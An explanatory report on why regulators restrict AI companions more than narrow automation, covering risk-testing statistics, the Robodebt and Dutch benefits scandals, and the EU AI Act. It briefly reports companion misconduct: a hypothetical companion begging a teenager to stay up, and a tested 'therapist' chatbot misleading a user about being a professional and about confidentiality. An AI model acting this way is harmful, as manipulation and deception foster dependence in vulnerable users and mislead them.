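# Why regulators accept narrow automation and resist open-ended AI companions

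## Bounded tasks, open-ended companions and how regulators judge risk

Regulators routinely approve artificial-intelligence systems that do one defined job. They have been more suspicious of systems meant to keep people company, restricting some, fining the makers of others and declining to certify still others. "Regulators" here means legislatures, supervisory agencies and the public bodies that buy technology. The pattern has large exceptions. The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts heavier duties on many narrow systems than on companions, and some public bodies buy companion robots for older people. Understanding why the treatment differs, and by how much, requires knowing how safety regulators decide that any product is acceptable.

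A bounded-task system has one stated job, a limited range of inputs and outputs, and a standard for judging whether an output is right. For example, a camera system at a toll gate reads number plates from photographs of cars. It outputs a string of letters and digits, which anyone can check against the photograph.

An AI companion is a conversational system or robot that people use, or that a company designs, for a continuing social or emotional relationship. One example is Replika, an app in which the user gets to know one artificial character over months or years. Such a system is open-ended, meaning that it has no fixed task or topics and its conversations have no set course or end point.

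Bounded tasks and open-ended companionship are two ends of a scale, and a general chatbot can extract dates from a contract and later console the same user. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, cite recent US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice; among teenagers, 12% used them for support or advice. Some users deliberately steer an all-purpose assistant into a relationship. Regulators writing a rule for "companions" therefore have to decide whether it applies based on how a product is designed or how people use it.

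### How product-safety law judges a risk

European law shows the ordinary method of judging risk most plainly, because the AI Act borrows much of its structure from older rules on consumer goods and machinery. The method starts with the system's intended purpose. In the European Commission's published text, *Article 3* defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The method also considers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside that purpose that could be expected from the way people behave.

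The assessor then looks for ways that use or misuse could hurt someone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), which contains the criteria for grading product risks, calls the sequence of events that leads to a harm a "harm scenario". The assessor estimates the severity and probability of the harm in each scenario. Risk combines the two, so a common nuisance and a very rare death can both require action.

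The AI Act's strictest testing duties apply to high-risk systems, a legal category of systems that are permitted but must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, providers must test such a system before sale against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds suited to its intended purpose. They must also reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable, but they need not eliminate it. Most of these duties apply only from December 2027. For ordinary consumer products, the European Union's general product-safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), requires an internal risk analysis before sale.

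The last step is monitoring, in which providers of high-risk systems gather experience from actual use and correct problems. The law classifies some events as serious incidents, including a death or serious harm to someone's health.

### The same steps with a toll camera and a companion

The toll camera is fairly easy to assess in this way. Its purpose can be stated in one sentence. The most likely harm is that the camera misreads a plate and the wrong driver gets a bill, complains and receives a refund from the operator. The metric is the share of plates it reads correctly in a set of photographs that people have already labelled. After launch, complaints show whether the tests predicted how well the camera would work in use.

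A companion is hard to assess first because its purpose is vague. "To be a friend" gives an assessor very little guidance on which situations to examine, and a provider can describe the product narrowly in one document and broadly in another. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address a version of this problem. If a provider presents a system as useful for nearly everything, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of its purpose unless the provider excludes them clearly and consistently. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes it. The guidelines are a non-binding draft and concern only the high-risk category, but the reasoning fits a company that advertises a companion as a comfort in difficult times and disclaims emotional support in the small print.

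Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that accuracy presupposes a standard for calling an output correct or incorrect. Such a standard exists for image recognition and credit scoring, but not for many of the jobs that people now give to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The paper's example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. Accuracy is even harder to define for a companion, because an agent at least has a goal. Suppose a user writes that she has had a bad day and wants to see nobody. A joke, some sympathy or a suggestion that she ring her sister might each be a good reply, and which is best depends on who she is and what she has written over the past month.

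That history also changes the product, because current companions draw on earlier conversations when they reply. A tester with a new account is therefore testing a different product from the one a user has after six months.

Cumulative harm, which comes from a pattern of interactions that may each be harmless alone, is the hardest problem for the method. One warm reply to a lonely person is fine, but hundreds that encourage the person to stay away from friends may not be. Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety tests which score single replies can overlook this kind of risk. They also explain why a threshold is hard to set. With a decision aid, researchers can say that reliance became overreliance when the user accepted a wrong or harmful output, but emotional support has no equivalent point.

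They coded 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, another companion service. Signs of emotional overreliance appeared in 72 of the conversations (63.2%) but in only 9.8% of the users' messages, and five conversations contained most of those messages. Harm was visible in 10.5% of the transcripts, so at least 60 of the 72 conversations with signs of overreliance contained no visible harm. A regulator who treated every sign as an injury would badly overcount, while one who sampled a few messages per user would mostly find nothing. The percentages are weak evidence about users in general, because people who donate their chats are not a random sample and a transcript misses whatever happens away from the screen.

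The study also gives some reason to think these signs can be measured, since language models could detect 12 of the 14 to the researchers' satisfaction. The two that no model caught were compulsive returning and the feeling of no longer needing to talk to other people. Both are very close to the usual meaning of emotional dependence, which is reliance on a system for comfort or emotional regulation that is hard to stop or that displaces other support. They were also the rarest signs, with six instances between them, so the models may have missed them because there were too few examples.

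The wording of the law does not cause this strain. The European Union's product-safety regulation counts a product as safe only if it is safe over the actual duration of use. It recognises serious risks whose effects are not immediate, and it directs assessors to consider children, older people and products that learn. The European Commission's training slides, *GPSR Presentation E Academy*, state that the regulation covers risks to mental health. An authority that wanted to examine slow psychological harm from a companion robot could rely on this wording, but it would have trouble finding a test for such harm.

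### What a run of clean tests can prove

The size of the trouble depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists apply it when a suspected side effect never appeared in the trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

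If the toll camera reads 10,000 test photographs without a mistake, its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a gate that a million cars pass each year, that rate still allows up to about 300 wrong bills. The operator can refund them all, and a regulator may well accept that.

Now suppose the harm is a suicide attempt to which a companion contributed, and the regulator wants evidence that it happens less than once per 100,000 user-years (a user-year is one person using the product for one year). By the rule of three, this would take about 300,000 user-years without a case, or thirty years for a trial with 10,000 volunteers. In practice, only sale to the public produces that much exposure, so the regulator would get the evidence only after deciding whether to allow the product. A product that met the bound could still be involved in up to ten such cases a year for every million users.

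Even this is the favourable version, since the rule holds only on several assumptions:

- The tests are independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are nearer to one test than to ten thousand, and a faulty update reaches every user of a companion at once.
- The tests resemble real use, including use by people in distress.
- Someone would notice the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper from medicine, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, at how many patients, and for how long.
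- The product and the rate of harm stay constant. Following 300,000 people for one year reveals nothing about a dependence that sets in during the third.
- The harm does not also occur for other reasons. If it strikes 10 people in 100,000 every year anyway, 300,000 user-years will contain about 30 cases even if the companion is blameless, and the regulator needs a comparison group instead of a clean record.

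Testing can provide strong evidence about common harms but much weaker evidence about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) analyses tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model. If the harm rate is at least 1%, requiring 299 clean prompts, meaning prompts that produce no harmful output, keeps the chance of wrongly certifying the model below 5%. But for any harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot double the odds that a model has half that rate rather than the full rate.

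One way round this is to use sharper tests instead of more of them. In Kaur's illustration, a procedure draws out harm from 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. A single run that produces no harm then yields as much evidence as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. For a companion, such a procedure would probably have to simulate months of a relationship with a user prone to dependence. That is much harder than writing a hostile prompt, though the mathematics doesn't rule it out.

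### Banning, age limits, refusal and silence

A regulator that has not approved a companion may have banned it, restricted it for minors, or refused to certify it. A ban stops the provider from supplying the product to anyone. A restriction for minors leaves adults free to use it, either because the regulator thinks adults can bear the risk or because the law gives it less power over what adults choose. A refusal to certify means that a body with the power to approve a product for a stated purpose has found the evidence inadequate, but the provider can often go on selling the same software without the official claim.

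Declining to decide is the regulatory response that is easiest to misread. No authority has reviewed the product, perhaps because nobody applied or no rule covers it, and people use it in the meantime. The lack of a decision shows neither resistance nor acceptance. Fines can also be misread, because regulators fine a company for breaking a particular duty, which may concern personal data or age checks and have little to do with companionship.

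### Four explanations for stricter treatment

When regulators treat companions more strictly than narrow systems, there are four possible reasons, and each would lead us to expect something different. The risk explanation is that companions do more harm, or worse harm. The unfamiliarity explanation is that companions are new and strange, and regulators would be cautious about them however harmful they were. The testing explanation is that, as just described, nobody can measure a companion's risk before release by the usual methods. The objection of principle is that a machine should not fill certain social roles, even if it fills them safely.

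| Explanation | Who faces restrictions | When | What eases them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The most harmful systems, narrow ones included, and the most vulnerable users first | After harm comes to light, or when there is good reason to expect it | Evidence that harm is rare or that a safeguard works |
| Unfamiliarity | Whatever seems new; older products that do equal harm escape | Early, when the product first becomes widely known | Time and exposure, even with no new safety data |
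| Testing | Anything open-ended, general assistants and agents included | Before release, at the point of approval | A test that regulators trust, or a narrower product that existing tests can handle |
| Objection of principle | Machines in roles such as friend, lover or therapist, however simple or well tested | As soon as a machine takes up the role | Neither evidence nor exposure, unless moral opinion changes |

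Real cases will seldom match one row neatly. A rule that relaxes over time fits both risk and unfamiliarity, because evidence about a product accumulates as people get used to it. A new law after a widely reported death also fits both, since the death is evidence of harm and the coverage alarms people. Protecting minors first fits the risk explanation, but it could also reflect an objection on principle, since many people who accept a machine as an adult's friend would object to one as a child's.

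The informative cases are those in which two possible explanations for regulators' decisions would lead to different outcomes. A robot pet with a handful of fixed responses is easy to test but still takes the place of a companion, so strict regulation of it would suggest an objection on principle rather than a concern about testing. A narrow system that met little resistance before it injured thousands of people would count against the idea that regulators simply follow risk. Surveys can show that the public dislikes machines in certain roles, but not that any regulator acted on that dislike. Official reasons also deserve some caution. An authority that objects to artificial friends on principle may still argue from risk, because a rule based on a stated harm is easier to defend in court.

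## Narrow automation that did serious harm: the Dutch and Australian benefits systems

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair show that automating a narrow task is not necessarily low-risk. The Australian software calculated whether people had received too much in benefits, and its central step was simple division. The Dutch model selected benefit claims for officials to check. Australia later refunded about 381,000 people, and the Netherlands has recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims.

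### How Robodebt turned a year's pay into a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone without work this fortnight can receive the full payment, even if she earned a lot six months ago. But the tax office holds income totals from employers that may cover a whole year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began using those totals to look for old overpayments.

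The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, described the procedure in an overview that the Tasmanian Times reprinted in its *Report* (2023):

1. Software compared the income that employers had reported with the income that the person had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
3. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the full year.
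4. In any fortnight where the average was high enough to reduce her benefit, the department assumed that it had overpaid her and demanded the money back. It could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (the real rules had more steps). Her pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

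| Each fortnight on benefit | Using her actual pay | Using the average |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit she received | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent debt is A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty. She declared everything correctly and owes nothing. The debt appears because averaging counts some of the wages she earned when she needed no help as income in the months when she wasn't earning.

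The same calculation gives the right answer for someone who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but many people on benefits have uneven earnings. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, in The Conversation, Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, gives students as an example. The academic year and the tax year do not coincide, so a student's annual total can cover both months of study and months of work.

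Data-matching predated Robodebt, but staff had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, even though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

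Many people never started looking for payslips. The department sent letters to old addresses and deliberately left out its compliance team's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

### Four years of warnings

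In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the department to use actual fortnightly income. The 2015 Cabinet proposal left averaging out and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing that proposal, and that another had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, in 2017. The Commission referred neither official to prosecutors, because it had too little evidence that a criminal court would admit.

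From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, the number of files its staff had once reviewed in a year. By December newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the software's rules matched the law. Members of an appeals tribunal disagreed and cancelled individual debts, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions. The department followed each decision for the person concerned but kept using averaging for everyone else.

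Two recipients took the department to the Federal Court in 2019. The government's chief legal adviser then advised the government that average earnings could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's earnings were steady. In November the court declared the same in the second case, and the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

The department could have tested the averaging rule against thousands of files in which staff had already established by hand what people earned. Running the rule on a few hundred of them would very likely have shown how often it was wrong, without the huge samples needed to detect rare harms. Instead the department launched the online system without properly evaluating its pilot. The Ombudsman's mistake also matters for testing, because software can follow its rules perfectly and still produce false debts if the rules measure the wrong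 thing.

### What the Dutch model did, and what officials and the law did

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and sets the final amount after the year ends, so it may demand repayment of money that a parent has already paid to a nursery.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to decide which claims its staff should check. It trained the model on past claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model then scored new claims on how likely they were to contain an error, and those with the highest scores went to an official. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory in 2020, and the following year it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse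 of nationality data. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why a claim had scored highly.

Officials, not the score itself, stopped payments and created debts, and they often cut off the allowance before they had finished checking. In some investigations they treated every parent who used a suspect childcare agency as a suspect. They also labelled some parents as acting with "intent or gross negligence", which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans.

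Until October 2019, the tax authority and the country's highest administrative court read the law to mean that a parent who could not account for part of the cost could lose the whole year's allowance. This made the repayment demands ruinous. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid her own €500 share might have to return all €10,000.

Much of this harm would have happened without the model. The compensation scheme covers benefit years from 2005, eight years before the model came into use, and the investigations of childcare agencies started from suspicions about the agencies. The model added to the harm by making people without Dutch nationality more likely to face checks that were already dangerous. The published total of victims does not show how many the model selected, so it would be wrong to blame the model for all of them.

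Parents and their lawyers exposed the affair with help from the National Ombudsman's 2017 report on 232 families, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a few persistent members of parliament. Here too a government lawyer had given a warning. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, now the state secretary responsible for compensation, advised the tax authority that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act.

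A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. It blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts, and the cabinet resigned the next month. A fuller parliamentary inquiry in 2024 again found failures in all three branches of the state.

The two cases also suggest that human involvement is not enough to prevent harm. Australia removed the staff who would have noticed that a debt made no sense. In the Netherlands, an official reviewed each claim the model flagged, but under rules that turned small errors into large debts.

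### Deaths and broken families

The Royal Commission identified at least three suicides resulting from Robodebt and was confident there had been others, the BBC reported in *Robodebt*. A figure of 2,030 deaths also circulates online. McCutchan, in *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, traced it to an official count of people who died at some point after receiving one of the scheme's income letters between July 2016 and October 2018.

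The department had sent 925,000 of these letters, and some people in any group that large will die within two years. The department did not record causes of death. Jane Pirkis, who directs a mental-health research centre at the University of Melbourne, told McCutchan that Australia had about 6,500 suicides in that period, so Robodebt would have had to cause nearly a third of them. She knew of no statistical analysis of suicides caused by the scheme. Three is therefore a minimum, and the real number is unknown.

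News reports have linked suicides to the Dutch affair as well, but neither parliamentary inquiry put a number on them. Some affected families had children taken into care. In a letter that 1848.nl published as *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), the Dutch government describes how state interventions accumulated in these children's lives, beginning with the wrongful demands for money. The government thereby acknowledges harm, but the letter does not establish how many children would have stayed at home if the tax authority had not pursued their parents.

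### What the governments have repaid

Australia could reverse the debts fairly mechanically, because the department had a name and an amount for each one. It refunded A$746 million, an average of just under A$2,000 per person, and cancelled a further A$1.751 billion. The government had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Compensation for the distress has taken longer. A 2021 class-action settlement paid out about A$112 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. SBS puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, an average of A$3,800 each. People who choose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

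The Dutch had a harder job because they had to reconstruct how officials had treated each family. The government told parliament's finance committee that 43,753 victims had been recognised by the end of 2025 (Vaste commissie voor Financiën, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). An initial check had missed 14,805 of these parents, about a third, who were recognised only after a full assessment. Courts had set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them.

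Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, whatever the original demand. About 60% received exactly that after the full assessment, and the average was about €40,400. Parents don't have to prove every loss to receive the flat minimum, but it matches the actual harm poorly, and by July 2026 the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) was responding to questions about possible overcompensation. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025.

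Parents with greater losses can claim more. Roughly 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and the government had settled about 3,300 of those claims. It wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. But Dagblad010 reported in *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) that the foundation handling most claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675.

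The cost to the Dutch state may still grow. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Within days, members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

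The repayments depended on features that many bounded tasks share. Each demand had a date and a sum that someone could check against payslips or nursery bills. In each country, a single government had taken the money and could return it. A person who has drifted away from her friends over a year of talking to a companion has no comparable document to bring to a court. But that difference concerns money, and the suicides and damage to families are about as hard to count and attribute here as they would be with a companion.

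### Power and scale

An assessor can tell from a narrow task what a system might get wrong, but very little about how much harm an error would do. The Australian and Dutch agencies could do serious harm without open-ended software. If a budgeting app used Robodebt's arithmetic to warn a user that she might owe money, it would be a nuisance, and she could delete it. The Australian department could deduct the supposed debt from her benefit, take her tax refund or send debt collectors, and it could make the same mistake about hundreds of thousands of people before a court ruled on it. In the Netherlands, the tax authority could stop payments that a parent needed in order to go to work.

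No outside agency had to approve either system before use, and the Australian Cabinet received a misleading description of what it was approving, so the two scandals don't show regulators knowingly accepting dangerous automation because it was narrow. Still, the risk explanation fits the early years poorly, because officials did little to resist systems that were doing great harm. It fits the later years better, because both governments changed course once courts and journalists had exposed the harm.

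The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a legal framework for automated decisions, and did not propose to ban their use for benefits. Under the framework, people could seek review of an automated decision, departments would explain the process in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also wanted a body with the power to audit such systems for fairness and technical soundness. Expert access might have mattered most, since the flaw in averaging is obvious to anyone who sees the rule. People already had a right of review under Robodebt, but the department got around it by treating each defeat as a single case. The Commission therefore also recommended publishing important first-instance rulings.

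European legislators have taken a similar approach. In the AI Act, they classified AI systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so public authorities may use them only under certain conditions.

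## The EU AI Act: stricter on many narrow systems than on companions

The Dutch childcare model would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act because a public authority used it to decide whose benefits to check. Robodebt's averaging rule would probably fall outside the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's current definition of an AI system, which covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs. Recital 12 excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, and spreading a year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights is such a rule.

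For software that counts as AI, a provider can work through the Act in order, checking first whether Article 5 bans the practice, then whether Article 6 makes the system high-risk, and then whether Article 50 requires any disclosures. A program that ranks job applicants must meet the full set of high-risk duties, while a text-based companion usually has little more than a duty to tell users it is a machine.

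### When manipulation is illegal

Article 5 contains a short list of banned practices, two of which could apply to a companion. Authorities can fine a company that breaks either ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), applies only if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
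- The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a weakness due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It does not require the system to use a particular technique or to impair the person's decision.

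Suppose a 15-year-old tells her companion that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be lonely and begs for ten more minutes. She stays, and after a year of this every night she is sleeping badly and has stopped seeing her friends. The begging looks like a manipulative technique. The Paris law clinic SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and the European consumers' organisation BEUC argue that the word "purposefully" in the Act's ban on such techniques refers to the product's intended use, not to what its developer had in mind, which would make this part of the ban easier to prove.

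Harm is harder to prove, because no single night did much damage and each decision was only to stay up another ten minutes. The ban can cover this kind of harm in principle, since Recital 29 includes harm that builds up over time and harm to psychological health. But an authority would still have to show that the companion distorted her behaviour, when exams or a quarrel at home might also explain the lost sleep and the lost friends. Because she is 15, the authority could use the ban on exploiting vulnerability without having to prove that the companion used a manipulative technique.

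A lonely man of 40 has less protection. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC point out that, under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, temporary loneliness does not count as a vulnerability, although lonely people are an obvious market for companions. They also object, correctly, that the threshold of significant harm permits some manipulation, but a ban with no threshold would cover much ordinary advertising. The stronger objection is that nobody knows where the threshold lies for dependence that does not lead to self-harm.

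### Two ways to become high-risk

Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if certain European product laws cover it, or cover a product in which it is a safety component, and require an outside body to assess the product before sale. These laws, listed in Annex I, include those on medical devices, lifts and toys. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only assists users or adds convenience does not perform a safety function just because it is part of a regulated product.

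Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which are grouped into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains specific uses, such as filtering job applications or grading students. Most are bounded tasks, and in most of them an organisation uses the output to make a decision about a person it has power over.

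Article 7 shows why legislators concentrated on such cases. Before adding a use to the annex, the Commission must consider factors including whether people can reasonably opt out of the result, whether they are in a weaker position than the organisation using the system, and whether the harm can be undone. Benefit claimants can't opt out of dealing with the benefits office, while companion users can in theory delete the app, although those who have become emotionally dependent on it may find that very hard.

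Some software in the eight areas does purely clerical work, and Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk. The exemption covers systems that:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review;
- prepare for an assessment.

The exemption is the only place where the Act is more lenient on a system because its task is narrow. The provider has to document why the exemption applies. It never applies to a system that profiles people, even if the task is narrow. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal traits, for example to predict how well someone will do a job.

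### Five products under the Act

| Product | Result | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts admissions papers by type | Exempt from high-risk duties | – |
| CV screener | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Text companion | Disclosure only, unless its conduct breaks Article 5 | 2 August 2026 |
| Companion that reads emotions from the face or voice | High-risk under Annex III, plus disclosure | 2 December 2027 for the high-risk duties |
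| Therapy chatbot sold as a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk under Article 6(1), plus disclosure | 2 August 2028 for the high-risk duties |

The sorter is used in education, an Annex III area, but it only separates transcripts from references and essays. Recital 53 lists classifying incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task. If the university used the same software to rank applicants by promise, the software would be evaluating people and would lose the exemption.

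The CV screener evaluates people from the start, and the full set of high-risk duties applies to it. But the provider of such a system carries out the assessment itself, so even here no agency approves the product before sale.

No entry in Annex III mentions friendship, entertainment or emotional support, so the text companion falls under Article 50 instead. Its provider must make sure users know by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The article does not require later reminders.

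A companion becomes high-risk if it uses emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as an image of a face. Inferring sadness from the message "I cried all morning" doesn't count, because the companion uses only the user's words. If it also analyzes her expression through the phone's camera, its provider must assess the foreseeable risks of the whole product, including emotional dependence. The provider can avoid the high-risk rules by leaving out the camera, though the user may become just as attached to the companion without it. Article 5 bans companions from inferring emotions from faces in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons.

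Medical device law determines the therapy chatbot's class. Gennari and Palmieri (2026) explain in *AI Companions for Mental Health* that software falls under that law if its maker intends it to treat or alleviate a disease. Its class then depends on the harm it could cause patients. If death cannot be ruled out, they expect the software to fall into the highest class, with outside assessment before sale and a safety report every year afterwards. Devices in the lowest class generally need no outside assessor, so they would not be high-risk under the AI Act.

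This route may soon matter less. At the end of 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I, as the Omnibus has already done for machinery, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Gennari and Palmieri expect such a move to put makers through two overlapping procedures. Article 2 suggests the opposite, because it applies only a handful of the Act's provisions directly to Section B products. A therapy chatbot would then fall mainly under medical device law.

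### The dates, and what a provider can write its way out of

Under the original Act, duties for Annex III systems were to start in August 2026 and those for regulated products in August 2027. The Omnibus postponed both because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. The disclosure duties were not postponed in the same way and have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. So until December 2027, a text companion has a disclosure duty under the Act that a CV screener lacks.

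Since a system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, a provider has an incentive to describe its product in a way that avoids the high-risk class. The Commission's draft classification guidelines limit this by not letting a provider disclaim in the small print a use that its marketing promotes. But Annex III has no entry for artificial girlfriends, so even openly advertising a product as one does not make it high-risk under that annex.

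### The Commission's first review

Article 112 requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the lists in Article 5 and Annex III need changing. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is the first such review. Officials consulted the member states and the public, and searched records of AI incidents.

Most member states at the meeting saw no need to change the prohibitions, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many felt the same about Annex III, and seven confirmed it in writing. They thought it was too early for changes because the prohibitions had applied only since February 2025, nobody was enforcing them yet, and the high-risk rules had not started to apply. One member state asked whether therapy chatbots sold as self-help tools should be high-risk.

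The public consultation drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and five from consumer organisations. Companions and mental-support chatbots came up repeatedly. About a fifth of respondents wanted to add to or extend Annex III. The European Commission reports that a substantial number found the existing list adequate, but it counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied.

Officials took the incidents mainly from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The monitor uses AI to collect reports from public sources, mostly the news, and held 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other European laws. Officials examined about 30%, or roughly 1,100 incidents, more closely. About two-thirds of these raised questions about the prohibitions, and the rest fell within the Annex III areas. The summaries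 were often too short to classify precisely, so the report gives only rough shares.

News reports are a poor way to find cumulative harm, because journalists will cover a death but rarely a man who sees his friends a little less each month. The data were also nearly a year old when the review appeared in May 2026. They cover the period of the first American lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, filed in October 2024, but end before the Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025 and other families sued Character.AI that September.

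The sorting was also weak because officials grouped incidents by the parts of the Act that might already deal with them. A companion incident could go under the prohibitions or the disclosure rules, but there was no group for serious harm from a use outside Annex III's eight areas. The exercise could therefore hardly have shown that companions needed their own area. The European Commission notes that it does not have to review the areas until August 2028.

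### What the Commission decided about companions

A use qualifies for Annex III only if it poses a demonstrable risk comparable to that of uses already listed. The European Commission describes the test as "not merely technological novelty or public concern". Officials who follow this rule cannot list companions just because they are strange or because people worry about them.

Officials also left some narrow systems off the EU AI Act's high-risk list. They left off cameras that detect traffic offences because the offences are usually administrative and the consequences are milder than those of a criminal case. They left off software for independent study because they had found little evidence of serious harm and no incidents.

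The European Commission made no such finding about companions. It accepted that self-help chatbots could damage users' mental health, but gave several reasons for not changing the lists. Medical device law covers chatbots that meet its definition, and Article 5 may cover the most harmful of the others. Disclosure may reduce some of the risk, and data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, add safeguards. Most of the remaining self-help chatbots would not fit any entry in Annex III. The Commission decided to monitor both companions and mental-support chatbots and collect more evidence.

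### How much the other rules cover

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested three products over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026, which provides some evidence on whether those rules are enough. They invented one user for each product and held conversations of about half an hour. "Mark", who wanted something like a girlfriend, used Replika. "Maya" took her problems, which included a violent relationship, to a "therapist" character on Character.AI. "Anna", a minor, used My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat.

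Disclosing that the chatbot was an AI did little to help Maya. Character.AI was the only one of the three to keep its AI notice visible throughout the conversation, which is more than Article 50 requires. But its therapist character gave contradictory answers about whether it was a real professional, assured her that their conversations would stay confidential, and did not change its tone when she described a child in danger. A notice corrects a user's false belief about what they are talking to, but it does not give them the number of a domestic violence helpline, and people can still depend on a companion they know is artificial.

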